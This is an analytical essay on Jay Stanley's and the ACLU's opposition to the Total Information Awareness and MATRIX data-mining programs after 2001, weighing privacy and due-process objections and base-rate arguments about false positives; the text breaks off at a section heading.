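# Jay Stanley on Total Information Awareness, MATRIX and data mining for terrorists

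## What Total Information Awareness and MATRIX were, and what Jay Stanley did

Jay Stanley is a senior policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which litigates and lobbies for constitutional rights in the United States. In 2002 he was communications director of its Technology and Liberty Program, and over the next two years he argued against two government systems developed in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Total Information Awareness (TIA) was a Pentagon research program. MATRIX, the Multistate Anti-Terrorism Information Exchange, was a police database that a private company in Florida ran for a group of states. Both were meant to find terrorists by searching records of everyday life, most of which belong to people who have done nothing wrong. Stanley and the ACLU objected that the government would be looking through everyone's life without a reason to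 suspect anyone, and that it would mostly turn up innocent people.

### Total Information Awareness

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds risky, long-range research for the US military. In January 2002 it set up an Information Awareness Office under John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former national security adviser to President Reagan. He was best known for the Iran-contra affair, in which Reagan officials secretly sold arms to Iran and passed the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. *Data Mining and Homeland Security* (Seifert, 2007), an overview written for Congress, notes that his appointment led many civil libertarians to doubt the motives behind the program. The office's first logo, an eye on top of a pyramid looking down over the globe, added to those doubts.

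At a DARPA conference in August 2002, Poindexter compared finding terrorists to finding submarines in a noisy ocean (Poindexter, 2002, *Overview of the Information Awareness Office*). Terrorists who plan an attack have to engage in transactions, and these leave traces in what he called the "transaction space", where everybody else's transactions are the noise.

TIA itself was the effort to combine components from several DARPA projects into a working prototype. One project, Genisys, aimed in part to let analysts treat databases scattered around the world "as if they were one". A query could reach records where they were already stored, so nobody would have to copy them all onto a single machine, though Poindexter also wanted large repositories for the relevant information that the tools extracted. Another project, Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery, looked for connections between people,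 organisations, places and things. Others translated foreign languages, recognised people at a distance or ran war games.

Stanley's first essay on the program included a DARPA chart's list of the kinds of transactions the system might cover: financial, education, travel, medical, veterinary, country entry, place and event entry, transportation, housing, critical resources, government and communications. Poindexter told his audience the list was meant to be inclusive.

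People soon disputed whether DARPA intended to search such records. Its director, Tony Tether, told Congress in May 2003 that TIA did not plan to use transaction data held by private companies. Stanley (2003), testifying to a Pentagon advisory committee the next month, contrasted that denial with the chart. I think most readers would agree that Stanley had the stronger case, since the chart and the speech both date from before the public outcry and are hard to square with what Tether said.

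The chart and the speech describe a goal, but the testing used other data. Poindexter planned a simulation that would generate billions of fake transactions, including some by a "red team" playing terrorists. According to the Congressional Research Service's March 2003 analysis, *Total Information Awareness Programs*, DARPA also tested tools on real data about Americans that intelligence agencies could already use under existing law. It ran these tests at an Army centre at Fort Belvoir, Virginia. It also tested some tools on information from prisoners at Guantanamo Bay. Neither account describes DARPA loading the country's bank or medical records.

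DARPA did not plan to operate the system itself. Edward Aldridge, the under secretary of defense in charge of technology, suggested that working prototypes would go to intelligence, counterintelligence and law enforcement agencies. Paul McHale, the assistant secretary for homeland defense, told Congress in March 2003 that he wanted civilians to run what he called an "intrusive but perhaps essential capability". DARPA could therefore say that it was only building a tool, and Stanley could reply that DARPA could not promise how others would use it.

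Estimates of TIA's cost varied with what was counted. Aldridge put it at $10 million for the 2003 fiscal year, while the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, put it at $112 million. The Congressional Research Service attributed the gap to the difference between the prototype and its parts. The $10 million paid for joining the parts together, while DARPA had requested $137.5 million for all sixteen projects in Poindexter's office, including that one. The office's projects came to $317 million over three years. Because some of them were older than TIA (work on machine translation had begun in 1997), the office-wide totals overstate the cost of the new idea, but the $10 million figure leaves out nearly everything TIA would have run on.

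In May 2003 DARPA changed the name to Terrorism Information Awareness.

### MATRIX

Hank Asher, the founder of the data company Seisint, told one of MATRIX's two origin stories to the journalist Robert O'Harrow in an interview, American RadioWorks' *Hank Asher*. On 13 September 2001, with a very large martini in hand, Asher realised that a program he had written to estimate people's wealth could be adapted to look for terrorists. Within thirty seconds, he said, he had 32,000 people "of interest". Around midnight the next day he telephoned Tim Moore, the head of the Florida Department of Law Enforcement, and by Monday morning there was a secure facility with computers on about twenty desks.

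The other account, from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), does not mention Asher. The DHS Privacy Office's *Report to the Public Concerning the Multistate Anti-Terrorism Information Exchange (MATRIX) Pilot* (2006) traces the project to meetings of state police officials who wanted to share data more easily. A coalition of states decided in May 2002 to combine criminal and public databases, and adopted the MATRIX name that October. The two accounts can both be true, since Asher was describing the software and his work with Florida, and the privacy office was describing the multistate project that came to use it. But Asher's account suggests that a data company was offering the police a way to spot unknown terrorists, while the DHS account suggests that the police wanted quicker access to files.

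The Justice Department gave the project $4 million in December 2002, and DHS added $8 million in July 2003. A Florida nonprofit, the Institute for Intergovernmental Research, administered the money, and the Florida police controlled who could log in. DHS provided its share under a "cooperative agreement" rather than an ordinary grant. The ACLU (2004) obtained the agreement, found that it gave the department "managerial oversight and control", and concluded that the federal government had become the senior partner. The DHS Privacy Office insisted that the states controlled the project. The agreement did give the department power to direct the project, but how much it used that power is less clear. The privacy office found that neither federal department ever carried out a formal, independent audit.

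Police officers used a search application called FACTS (Factual Analysis Criminal Threat Solution). Krouse (2004) writes in *The Multi-State Anti-Terrorism Information Exchange (MATRIX) Pilot Project* that it could find vehicles from part of a licence plate, chart a person's associates, map crimes and put together photo line-ups. It searched more than 3.9 billion public records, which Seisint kept in a single database on its premises until April 2004, when the MATRIX board decided to let each state keep its own data. For its first months, MATRIX was therefore more centralised than the distributed design Poindexter had described for TIA.

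The project's website listed what the system held. There were pilot licences, aircraft and boat ownership, property records, corporate filings, liens, bankruptcies and professional licences, and also files that police had long used, such as criminal histories, prison records, vehicle registrations and driver's licences with their photographs. Seifert also found federal terrorist watch lists on it, and a catch-all for commercial information that was public or that federal law allowed. A second official list named what MATRIX left out:

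- airline reservations and other travel records
- telephone logs
- credit and debit card numbers, bank accounts, and mortgage or car payments
- purchases (from "most sources", in Krouse's version)
- magazine subscriptions and mailing lists
- birth certificates, marriage licences and divorce decrees
- utility bill payments

Other accounts differ somewhat. The ACLU's *Data Mining Moves into the States* repeated an inventory from the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* that included credit information and marriage and divorce records. The marriage and divorce records directly contradict the official list, and the credit information contradicts the Florida police, who told Congress that MATRIX did not query credit histories. However, Seisint had named credit history among the ingredients of its earlier terrorist scores, so it could evidently obtain that data.

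A few months later the ACLU's *MATRIX* paper of February 2004, drawing on documents from several states, added gun licences, voter registrations, utility connections and address histories showing everyone a person had lived with. These are easier to reconcile with the official account, because a record of an electricity account need not include the bills, and the catch-all category for commercial information could cover a good deal. The same paper put the commercial records alone at more than 20 billion, while the official figure was 3.9 billion public records. MATRIX officials declined to describe their commercial sources in detail, so outsiders had no good way to settle the differences.

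### Two kinds of search

A subject-based search starts from a person, vehicle or address that investigators already have a reason to examine. For example, if a witness to a hit-and-run remembers half a licence plate, an officer can search a database for matching cars. Pattern-based data mining starts with no suspect and searches a whole population's records for a pattern that is supposed to indicate guilt. Credit card companies routinely do this with software that has learned from a huge number of past purchases what fraud tends to look like. The software checks every customer's spending against that pattern.

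A separate question, where the pattern comes from, caused a lot of confusion. Seifert uses "data mining" only for software that discovers patterns nobody had thought of. By that definition, a shopkeeper who guesses that people who buy hammers also buy nails, and then checks, is not data mining. Tether was using this narrow sense when he told Congress that DARPA was not pursuing data mining. He said TIA's analysts would imagine an attack, work out what traces the preparations would leave, and look for those traces in the databases. But a search like that still begins without a suspect, so it is pattern-based even if a person thought up the pattern.

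Some real cases fall in between. Krouse describes one from before the 2001 attacks. DNA had linked several sexual assaults, one of them a murder, in Philadelphia and Fort Collins, Colorado. The Philadelphia police asked Seisint for a list of men who had lived in both cities at the relevant times, and got 40 names, reportedly including the rapist's. The police had no suspect, and nearly everyone on the list was innocent. But unlike someone looking for terrorists who have not yet done anything, they had a known crime and solid evidence of where the culprit had been.

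### Stanley's papers, and the wider opposition

Stanley's name is on the ACLU's main papers about TIA. The three MATRIX papers list no author, and their dates come from the ACLU's index page, *MATRIX*.

- December 2002: an essay on whether the threat from TIA was overblown. Stanley signed it, and argued from DARPA officials' own speeches that it was not.
- 15 January 2003: the ACLU's *Bigger Monster, Weaker Chains* (2003), a broader report on surveillance in America, by Stanley and Barry Steinhardt, the director of the Technology and Liberty Program.
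- 19 May 2003: the ACLU's *Total Information Compliance* (2003), a set of questions for the Pentagon to answer in a report that it owed Congress the next day. The cover names only the program, but a line inside credits Stanley.
- 19 June 2003: Stanley's testimony to the Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee, which the Pentagon had formed after the controversy over TIA. It reuses long stretches of the May paper.
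- 30 October 2003: *Data Mining Moves into the States*, the first MATRIX brief, unsigned.
- 10 February 2004: *MATRIX: Myths and Reality*, unsigned.
- 20 May 2004: a second MATRIX brief, on newly released documents, unsigned.
- August 2004: *The Surveillance-Industrial Complex*, by Stanley, on how the government draws private companies into surveillance.

Stanley helped to publicise the ACLU's MATRIX work. On the day of the May 2004 brief, he emailed its findings to the journalist Declan McCullagh, who posted the message to his mailing list as *ACLU details problems with Matrix data-mining program* (McCullagh, 2004). Stanley wrote of "our findings" but did not claim to have written the brief, and a communications director would send such an email whoever wrote the brief. Steinhardt also spoke for the ACLU, calling MATRIX "the state version of TIA" in The Vindicator's *Privacy issues arise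 over database*. The MATRIX papers are best credited to the ACLU.

Stanley joined a fight over TIA that had already begun. His first essay replied to people, including some at the Pentagon and the conservative Heritage Foundation, who were complaining that the furor was exaggerated. Much of that furor came from the right. William Safire, a conservative columnist at the *New York Times*, called TIA a "super-snoop's dream", and the ACLU recounted that conservative talk radio hosts worried about what a left-leaning administration might do with it. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, wrote to senators that it doubted TIA could work. The *Total Information Awareness* page of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, includes a letter of opposition that the group signed with many other organisations. In Congress, Ron Wyden,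 a Democrat, wrote the amendment that forced the Pentagon to report on the program, and Charles Grassley, a Republican, was among the members who proposed limits on data mining.

In his testimony, Stanley credited the point about false alarms to several experts, including the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers and the security writer Bruce Schneier.

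## Searching everyone without suspicion: the dispute over privacy and due process

Stanley borrowed his objection about false alarms from computer scientists, and a sufficiently accurate system would have resolved it. His privacy objection applied even to a system that worked, because a computer would have to search everyone's records, without suspicion, before it could flag anybody.

### Individualized suspicion

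Stanley started his December 2002 essay from Poindexter's remark that the system must "detect, classify, identify, and track terrorists". Investigators who do not yet know who the terrorists are cannot look up their files, so they must sort through everyone's. A computer can discard Poindexter's "noise" only after examining it. Tracking makes the problem worse, because once analysts settle on a suspect, they will want to know what he did in the preceding months, and they can find out only if somebody kept his records when he still looked like everyone else.

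Stanley's best evidence came from Ted Senator, who ran the Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery project. Senator told the August 2002 DARPA conference that he had made more than 25 "transactions" to attend it, including e-mails to friends and arrangements with his wife and children. He expected the most dangerous terrorists to look equally ordinary, so software that searched for unusual behaviour would miss them. In principle, he said, "we must track all the needle pieces all of the time".

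Defenders disputed that TIA would search everyone. Michael Scardaville, a policy analyst at the Heritage Foundation, wrote in *TIA Targets Terrorists, Not Privacy* (2002) that "only those already identified as terrorists have anything to fear". He understood from Senator that analysts would begin with people whom intelligence agencies already suspected. That was true of part of the program, but DARPA also hoped for warnings about "known or, more important, unknown individuals or groups", according to its *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003). By February 2003, Scardaville was also describing pattern-based queries, in *The Need to Protect Civil Liberties While Combating Terrorism*, which he wrote with his colleague Paul Rosenzweig, a former prosecutor. Stanley was right that this part of TIA meant searching everyone.

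Stanley thought data mining for terrorists broke the rule of individualized suspicion, under which the government may investigate a person only if it has a reason to suspect that person of wrongdoing. *Statement of Jay Stanley* (Stanley, 2003) gives the example of a security agent who imagines an attack by people who have recently bought several garden hoses. To find such people, the system has to check everyone in the database for hose purchases. In effect, the government asks each person a question about their life without their knowledge, and takes the answer from a record they may not know exists. They have no chance to correct a mistake or explain that they have a large garden.

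Whether a search is objectionable depends on what prompted it and how much the records reveal, as well as how many people it covers. An objection based on numbers alone would also apply to an officer searching a state's vehicle registrations for a partial licence plate after a hit-and-run. That search covers every car owner in the state, but hardly anyone minds, because the officer has a crime to solve and the registrations reveal very little.

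Rosenzweig and Scardaville's example does much better on both counts. Analysts receive credible intelligence that al-Qaeda is smuggling the ingredients of sarin, a nerve gas, into the country on flights from Germany during a particular month. They search existing government records for foreigners who arrived on those flights and compare the names with lists of known or suspected terrorists. They look into purchases only after this, and only for the few people who remain. Nobody on the flights was personally under suspicion at the start, so Stanley's principle, strictly applied, would forbid this search too, which seems excessive. But DARPA expected its analysts to think up attacks in advance, and a query based on an imagined attack is much more like the garden hose example than the sarin one.

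### People on lists

Due process means fair procedure before the state harms someone, including notice and a chance to answer. Stanley pointed to two lists that had offered neither. After the 2001 attacks, the FBI's "Project Lookout" gave companies a list of hundreds of people the Bureau was seeking. The list was full of mistakes and included many people the Bureau only wanted to talk to, yet it circulated widely, and nobody knows how many people lost jobs because of it. The government's no-fly list had also caught hundreds of innocent travellers, who faced intense searches every time they flew and could not find out how they had got onto the list or how to get off it.

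The two lists Stanley described show how the government treated people it had wrongly named, and TIA could have exposed many more people to the same treatment. The lists are not evidence that TIA would have flagged the wrong people, because neither, as he described them, came from pattern-based data mining.

DARPA had a poor answer to this. It argued that TIA raised no particular concern about accuracy, because the tools would use other people's data as it was. DARPA promised to show that its search tools were accurate, meaning that a query should return only the information that answered it. It treated whether the tools could find terrorists as a separate question. A search for people who had bought several garden hoses could pass DARPA's test even if everyone it returned was a gardener. Under the controls DARPA listed, the gardeners would not have been told that they were under investigation.

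Rosenzweig recognized the gap and in September 2003 called for "a robust legal mechanism for correcting false positive identifications" (The Heritage Foundation's *Defending the Pentagon's Information Awareness Program* (2003)), but he did not describe how it would work. It would at least require telling people that the system had flagged them, which investigators chasing a suspected terrorist would be very reluctant to do.

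### Changed behaviour and spreading uses

Stanley also thought that a search system would harm people it never flagged. Employees who might be watched at any moment behave as though they are being watched, and he expected citizens to do the same. He called potential monitoring "just as potent a source of control as actual monitoring". He compared TIA to the atomic bomb, which changed the world just by existing.

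This is probably overstated. He cited no research on how people react when officials can search their purchases, and someone who has never heard of TIA will not shop differently because of it. It is easier to believe that people who know officials may look through such records will sometimes hesitate before giving money to an unpopular cause.

Stanley's prediction that TIA's uses would spread is stronger. He expected officials to extend it "from terrorists to murderers to thieves", and there is no obvious place to stop, since nobody will defend murder or theft. In his May 2003 paper for the ACLU, he only asked whether the system's operators would grow frustrated at gaps in its coverage and seek more records. By June he asserted that they would, and that they would become a political force.

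Heritage largely shared this worry. Rosenzweig (2003), in *Where and When Can the Government go to Prevent Terrorist Attacks?*, warned Congress about "mission creep" and wanted a law to keep TIA out of drug and violent crime cases. He also thought people had good reason to fear political misuse, given how the FBI had treated the government's opponents in the 1960s and 1970s. He proposed that Congress authorise the system for five years at a time, with criminal penalties for abuse. Scardaville's 2002 article suggests that such a limit on TIA's use is hard to keep. He insisted on limiting TIA to terrorism, but two paragraphs later proposed limited "spin-offs" for tracking epidemics and checking airline passengers.

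Rosenzweig (2003) also appealed to history in *Securing Freedom And The Nation*. He argued that after the Sedition Act of 1798, Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus, the prosecutions of dissenters during the First World War and the internment of Japanese Americans, the balance swung back towards liberty once the danger had receded. But in the same testimony he warned that the war on terrorism had no foreseeable end, and it is hard to see what would restore the balance if the danger never officially recedes. Stanley also worried about a permanent institution, which could easily outlast the emergency.

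### Safeguards in the software

The defenders' strongest argument was that good software could search the records while exposing hardly anyone. Poindexter told an audience in August 2002 that he wanted "both security and privacy". He had asked a DARPA panel to study how to achieve both and had begun talks with the National Academy of Sciences about a longer study. He thought policy would have to develop alongside the technology.

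Rosenzweig described a system that would first separate names from transactions. An analyst would then search the anonymous records for a pattern, such as bulk purchases of the ingredients for the poison ricin. If the search found a buyer, someone independent would decide whether the result justified an investigation, and the analyst would learn the name only after that decision. Rosenzweig wanted a trusted third party to control the names, and by September 2003 he wanted a federal judge to approve each disclosure. He also argued that automated screening could enhance privacy, because human screeners can be arbitrary or biased, and under this system a human would look only at the few people flagged as suspicious.

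Stanley replied with a thought experiment in which government computers transcribed every telephone call in the country and alerted the authorities only to conversations that matched a threat scenario. The authorities would need a warrant to learn who was speaking. Stanley thought people would still feel that the government was listening and would still watch what they said. He thought it "would be of little comfort" that the informant was a computer.

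This argument refutes the claim that anonymity solves the problem, but anonymity would still help, because an analyst who cannot see names cannot look up a neighbour or an ex-wife. Stanley's imaginary system also involves some of the most intimate records there are, and he conceded that courts at the time would have found it unconstitutional. One hose purchase reveals much less than a phone call, though he could fairly answer that TIA would assemble thousands of such records about each person.

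Neither man directly addressed a bigger difficulty, which is that the judge's main evidence against the anonymous buyer would be that he fits the pattern. A court order would therefore reflect individualized suspicion only if fitting the pattern is itself good evidence of guilt. It may be when someone buys ricin ingredients in bulk, but it plainly is not when someone buys garden hoses.

The privacy software was also unfinished. In the 2003 fiscal year DARPA budgeted $3.9 million for it, against about $23.5 million for Genisys and link discovery. DARPA planned to have "virtually centralized databases with no practical size limit" by September 2005, and software to detect privacy violations automatically a year later.

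DARPA also planned audit trails, which would record who had used the system and what they did with it in a log that nobody could alter, so that analysts could not misuse private data without leaving evidence. This is a good safeguard against rogue employees. But Stanley complained that DARPA had thought only about misuse, when the greater danger lay in "ever-expanding authorized uses". If a search for petty thieves were authorised, the log would record it, but nobody would be punished for it. Rosenzweig wanted to let victims of abuse sue, but he would have given notice of a search to the company holding the data, so the people whose records were searched might never learn that they had grounds to sue.

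The dispute over distributed databases was less one-sided than Stanley suggested. DARPA argued that leaving records in place and extracting only what answered a specific query was safer than having the government collect everything. Stanley called this "a distinction without a difference", because an analyst at a screen cannot tell one big database from many connected ones. In May he wrote that the design "makes no difference for privacy", and in June he softened this to "little difference". The later wording is more accurate. Stanley was right about what the analyst can see, which is most of what matters, but a bank that keeps its own records can refuse a request or challenge it in court, and a thief who breaks into one government computer does not get everything. The first protection depends on whether the company has a legal right to refuse and wants to use it, and a company that sells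 personal data usually will not want to.

Heritage fairly complained that the opposition to TIA was too broad. Much of TIA's research, such as translating Arabic and connecting intelligence agencies over a secure network, had little to do with searching the public's records. According to Rosenzweig, Pentagon lawyers were so unsure what Congress's restrictions covered that they told DARPA not to sign an agreement that would have let the FBI join the network. In May, Stanley had mentioned language translation as the kind of bold DARPA research that might be admirable. His June request that the committee recommend shutting TIA down went further than his arguments supported.

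### Records held by companies

DARPA's final defence was that TIA would obey the law. It told Congress that the program would give the government no data it could not already lawfully get, and it recommended no new statutes. Edward Aldridge had made a similar promise in November 2002, when he told reporters that police using the technology would have to go through "whatever legal proceedings they would go through today".

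Stanley answered that no such proceedings existed for much of the data. Companies held most of the details of people's lives, and the law did little to stop them from giving or selling those details to the government. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the files that the government may keep on citizens who are not under investigation. But the FBI reportedly had an $8 million contract that let its agents look people up in the files of ChoicePoint, a data aggregator, instead. The new medical privacy rules also gave police broad access to patients' records.

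Stanley won this argument, and Rosenzweig's testimony largely shows why. The Supreme Court had held that people have no constitutional expectation of privacy in information they give to others, including banks, airlines and credit card companies. Congress had passed privacy laws for some of these records, but nearly all of them made exceptions for criminal and national security investigations. The police did need a subpoena, a formal demand for documents, to *compel* a bank to hand over its records, so "no legal proceedings" would be too strong a description for everything on TIA's list. Stanley was right about data that a company was willing to sell or volunteer. A year later Rosenzweig and Dempsey (2004), in *Technologies That Can Protect Privacy as Information Is Shared to Combat Terrorism*, acknowledged the "limited applicability of current privacy laws" to digital data and called for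 new policies.

DARPA also conceded that TIA could eliminate the "practical obscurity" of scattered records, meaning the privacy people have because finding everything about them takes so much work. Fred Cate, the law professor who drafted the advisory committee's report, later argued that much of Americans' privacy had rested on this difficulty (Cate (2008), in *Government Data Mining*). If so, a program could take away much of people's privacy without breaking any existing law.

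Rosenzweig proposed rules stricter than the law. He would have let the government query company databases only "at the 'retail' level", when it had a particular reason to investigate and notified the company, and he opposed "wholesale" collection such as taking every transaction processed by Citibank. It is unclear how much pattern-based data mining these rules would allow. Investigators with a tip about ricin could ask chemical suppliers about one class of sale, but an analyst could not test imagined attack patterns against all transactions.

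### What the advisory committee recommended

Stanley had asked the Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee to answer "no" when it considered whether the Pentagon should pursue TIA. Congress had already cut off most of the program's money by the time the committee reported in March 2004. In *Safeguarding Privacy in the Fight Against Terrorism*, the committee called TIA "a flawed effort to achieve worthwhile ends". It criticized the program's perceived insensitivity to privacy, the way DARPA presented it to the public, and its unclear and inconsistent descriptions. These complaints are mostly about how DARPA handled TIA, and are much milder than Stanley's. The committee considered data mining "a vital tool in the fight against terrorism", and thought that in many settings it might intrude less than the alternatives.

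The committee came much closer to Stanley's position on suspicion. It saw a risk that searching people's personal data without an adequate basis, when they had done nothing to warrant it, would revive the "general searches" that the framers wanted the Bill of Rights to prevent. It therefore treated searches based on particularized suspicion separately from other searches of Americans' data. It also discussed the risks of chilling effects, false positives and mission creep.

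The committee recommended regulating data mining. ASIS's *Digging Deeper into Data Mining* (2004) reported that the head of an agency would have to authorise it in writing, and that the Pentagon would appoint a senior privacy officer. The committee also wanted minimum technical requirements for acquiring and using data, and more research into privacy tools (Nextgov's *Group issues privacy tips*, 2004). *Pentagon Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee urges data mining framework* (Onley, 2004) reported that it also wanted a panel of outside advisers. Because other agencies were doing similar things, the committee made recommendations for the whole government and asked the president and Congress to help build a legal framework. It agreed with Rosenzweig that such searches should be allowed but, on Stanley's strongest point, it did not accept DARPA's view that existing law was enough.

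By early 2026 the gap over purchased data had narrowed in one place but otherwise remained open. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a customer's location history, but government agencies kept buying similar data from brokers without one. The House of Representatives passed a bill to stop them, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, in April 2024, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The issue returned in February 2026, when the Pentagon pressed the AI company Anthropic to permit all lawful uses of its models and Anthropic refused to drop its ban on mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon said it had no interest in such surveillance, which it called illegal. In a public statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued, much as Stanley had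 against Aldridge, that the government could lawfully buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could now combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

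## Whether pattern searches can find terrorists: the dispute over false positives

Stanley used simple arithmetic to explain why he doubted that pattern searches could catch terrorists. People arguing over safeguards had assumed that the searches might.

### Stanley's calculation

In May and June 2003, Stanley supposed that 1,000 terrorists were living among 300 million innocent people in the United States, and that a system judged 99% of each group correctly. It would flag 990 terrorists and 3 million innocent people. Only about one in 3,000 of the people flagged would be a terrorist, and the authorities would not know which one.

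He worked out two other cases as well. The last column here follows from his figures.

| Terrorists judged correctly | Innocent people judged correctly | Terrorists flagged | Innocent people flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 99.99% | 1,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 31 |
| 99% | 99% | 990 | 3,000,000 | 1 in 3,031 |
| 50% | 97% | 500 | 9,000,000 | 1 in 18,001 |

The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem, which Floyd Rudmin, a professor at a Norwegian university, later used against the National Security Agency's surveillance, according to Schneier (2006), in *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy*. Suppose there are T terrorists and N innocent people, and the system flags a share s of the terrorists and a share f of the innocent. The chance that a flagged person is a terrorist is then

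sT / (sT + fN)

False positives are a problem because the base rate, the share of the population who are terrorists, is so low. Stanley assumes a population 300,000 times the number of terrorists, so even a small false positive rate would produce far more false alarms than real catches. A system that caught every terrorist could wrongly flag only one innocent person in 300,000 if half its flags were to be right.

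In a December 2002 essay that he reprinted in *Essays on Terrorism* (Kuipers, 2006), Kuipers, one of the experts Stanley credited, had compared the search to screening a whole population for a rare disease. He assumed 250 terrorists among 250 million people and a test that was right 99.9% of the time, which gave about 250,000 false alarms, or one real terrorist per 1,000 flags. He added that if one in 1,000 of the wrongly accused (or a relative) became a terrorist as a result, the screening would create as many terrorists as it caught. He admitted that this last rate was a guess, so the break-even result is weakly supported.

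Schneier (2003), whom Stanley also credited, discussed an FBI database of criminal records that the Justice Department had just exempted from a legal accuracy requirement. He assumed that one person in 10,000 was guilty. On that assumption, police who arrested everyone listed as guilty would arrest one innocent person for every 100 guilty people if one entry in a million were wrong, but 100 innocent people for every guilty person if one entry in 100 were wrong.

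The same arithmetic explains why banks can catch fraud this way. Schneier (2006), in *Data Mining for Terrorists*, put the number of credit cards in the United States at 900 million, of which thieves use about 10 million a year. Stanley's 99% test would flag 9.9 million of the stolen cards and 8.9 million good ones, so more than half the flagged cards would be stolen. When a flag is wrong, the bank usually has to do little more than make a phone call.

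In *Letter from ACM Senate Committee on Armed Services Leaders* (2003), the Association for Computing Machinery's US policy committee (USACM) presented a similar calculation to senators. It supposed that a system checked everyone's records monthly with 99.9% accuracy, which it thought unachievable, and concluded that as many as 3 million citizens a year could be wrongly identified. This figure is probably much too high. An error rate of 0.1% gives roughly 300,000 people a month, and the yearly total reaches 3 million only if the system flags mostly different people each time. Someone whose habits cause a false alarm in January will probably cause another in February. Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003) made this correction in *Information Awareness*, and thought that assuming different people each month could inflate the total as much as tenfold.

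Stanley's figure of 1,000 terrorists, on the other hand, favors the system, because he thought probably only a handful of people were planning attacks. With ten terrorists instead of 1,000, the 99% system would be right about once in 300,000 flags.

But a search can be useful even when very few of its leads are good. Piatetsky-Shapiro (2002), in *Can Total Information Awareness work*, pointed out that police hunting the Washington sniper that autumn had received more than 20,000 tips, of which seven were good, or about one in 2,900. The ratio in Stanley's main example is almost the same, but the search he describes is hopeless because it flags too many people to investigate. If an agent needed a day to clear each person, 20,000 tips would keep 80 agents busy for a year. Three million flags would need 12,000 agents, which was roughly the FBI's entire force of special agents.

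By that standard, Stanley's most optimistic case looks quite good. A list of 31,000 people that included every terrorist in the country would be extremely useful to the police, however much it harmed the 30,000 innocent people on it. Stanley called such accuracy "completely unrealistic", and his conclusion depends on that judgement, because the formula can be used with any level of accuracy.

### Reasons to expect low accuracy

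The best reason to agree with Stanley came from Herb Edelstein, a data mining specialist. Jarrett House North's *Finally, a decent technical critique of TIA* (2003) summarises his critique. Edelstein argued that credit card companies have millions of past frauds to learn from, but TIA would have had only a handful of domestic terrorists, and later terrorists would avoid whatever had exposed earlier ones.

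Edelstein also explained why a single accuracy figure means little here. If there are 1,000 terrorists among 220 million people aged 16 and over, a program that declares everyone innocent will be right more than 99.999% of the time but won't catch any of the terrorists.

Stanley added that TIA could search only information recorded in databases. Cash purchases and black-market deals leave no entry, and a careful terrorist will prefer them. As the system grew to cover more of everyone's activities, he wrote, terrorists "may be the last people covered". For example, before the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Terry Nichols paid cash for fertiliser under one false name, and Timothy McVeigh rented the truck under another. The hijackers of 11 September were much less careful and booked their flights in their own names.

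Taipale (2003), a lawyer who ran a technology policy centre, answered the objection about evasion in *Data Mining and Domestic Security* by pointing out that people still lock their doors even though burglars can defeat locks. A terrorist who has to stay out of the records must go to extra trouble, and may make mistakes that give him away. This is a good argument that a system could catch some terrorists who try to avoid it, but it does not address the problem of the system flagging innocent people.

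Bad records would make the searches less accurate. TIA would have had to match files from fifty state licence bureaus and hundreds of utilities and lenders, and USACM warned that stolen identities would fill those files with misleading entries. Taipale replied that data miners routinely clean their data. He also cited the data engineer Jeff Jonas's view that working out which records belong to the same person was already a "solved problem".

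### Searching for a scenario

DARPA's director accepted much of the criticism. In a written statement to Congress, Tether (2003) said that DARPA preferred to search for attacks that experts had imagined, partly for fear of unmanageable false positives. His example was a truck bomb plot, which DARPA would look for by searching for foreign visitors who were staying in cities, buying large amounts of fertiliser and renting trucks. He imagined that 17 people might fit this pattern.

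This is a serious reply. Nobody has to learn the pattern from past attacks, so the shortage of examples that Edelstein cites matters much less. A query that combines several unusual conditions can also have a false positive rate far below 1%. Seventeen people out of 300 million is about one in 18 million, which is much lower than any error rate in Stanley's table.

Miller (2003) also thought that models drawn from intelligence were more likely to help against terrorism than the methods credit card companies use. His deliberately simple example was someone who rents a car, buys a mobile phone, buys explosives and takes a one-way train. Buying explosives is nearly all that sets this person apart, since a great many travellers do the other things.

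But Tether's denial that DARPA was pursuing data mining was too sweeping. Ted Senator had told the August 2002 conference that the work included "learning what patterns discriminate between legitimate and suspicious behavior". His project also helped fund research by Jensen and his colleagues, who worked on software that learns from connected records.

Stanley replied that a scenario helps only if it is accurate. Analysts can imagine a nearly infinite number of attacks, and many would involve purchases that hundreds of thousands or even millions of people make. He also expected that analysts who kept adjusting and rerunning their scenarios would end up doing something close to data mining. He warned that even if DARPA understood the limits of statistical searches, the FBI might try them later.

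He was right that the results from many scenarios add up. If each of 10,000 queries returned 17 different people, the list would reach 170,000, more than the 120,000 names that Seisint's terrorist scores had produced. Narrow queries also miss people. Tether's truck bomb query would have missed the Oklahoma City bombers because they were Americans. Without the condition about foreign visitors, the query would return many farmers, and it might still have failed to link the fertiliser to the truck because the bombers used a different false name for each.

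But Stanley gave no reason to think every scenario would be speculative. When analysts have credible intelligence about a particular plot, as in Rosenzweig and Scardaville's sarin example, they can search for something specific among relatively few people. His reply is a good objection to searching everyone's purchases for signs of thousands of imagined attacks, but a much weaker objection to a few queries based on real information.

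Tether's other example supports pattern searches less than it seems to. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives, he imagined analysts asking how someone might use an aircraft as a weapon. They would then ask whether anyone was learning to fly in unusual circumstances, perhaps without caring about landing, and an FBI memo about flight schools would have "popped up". It might well have, but the FBI already had the memo, and finding it did not require searching anybody's purchases. Tether told the subcommittee that data mining was the easiest part of TIA and that getting agencies to collaborate was the real work. This is a good case for better sharing of intelligence, to which Stanley's calculation does not apply.

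### Testing in stages

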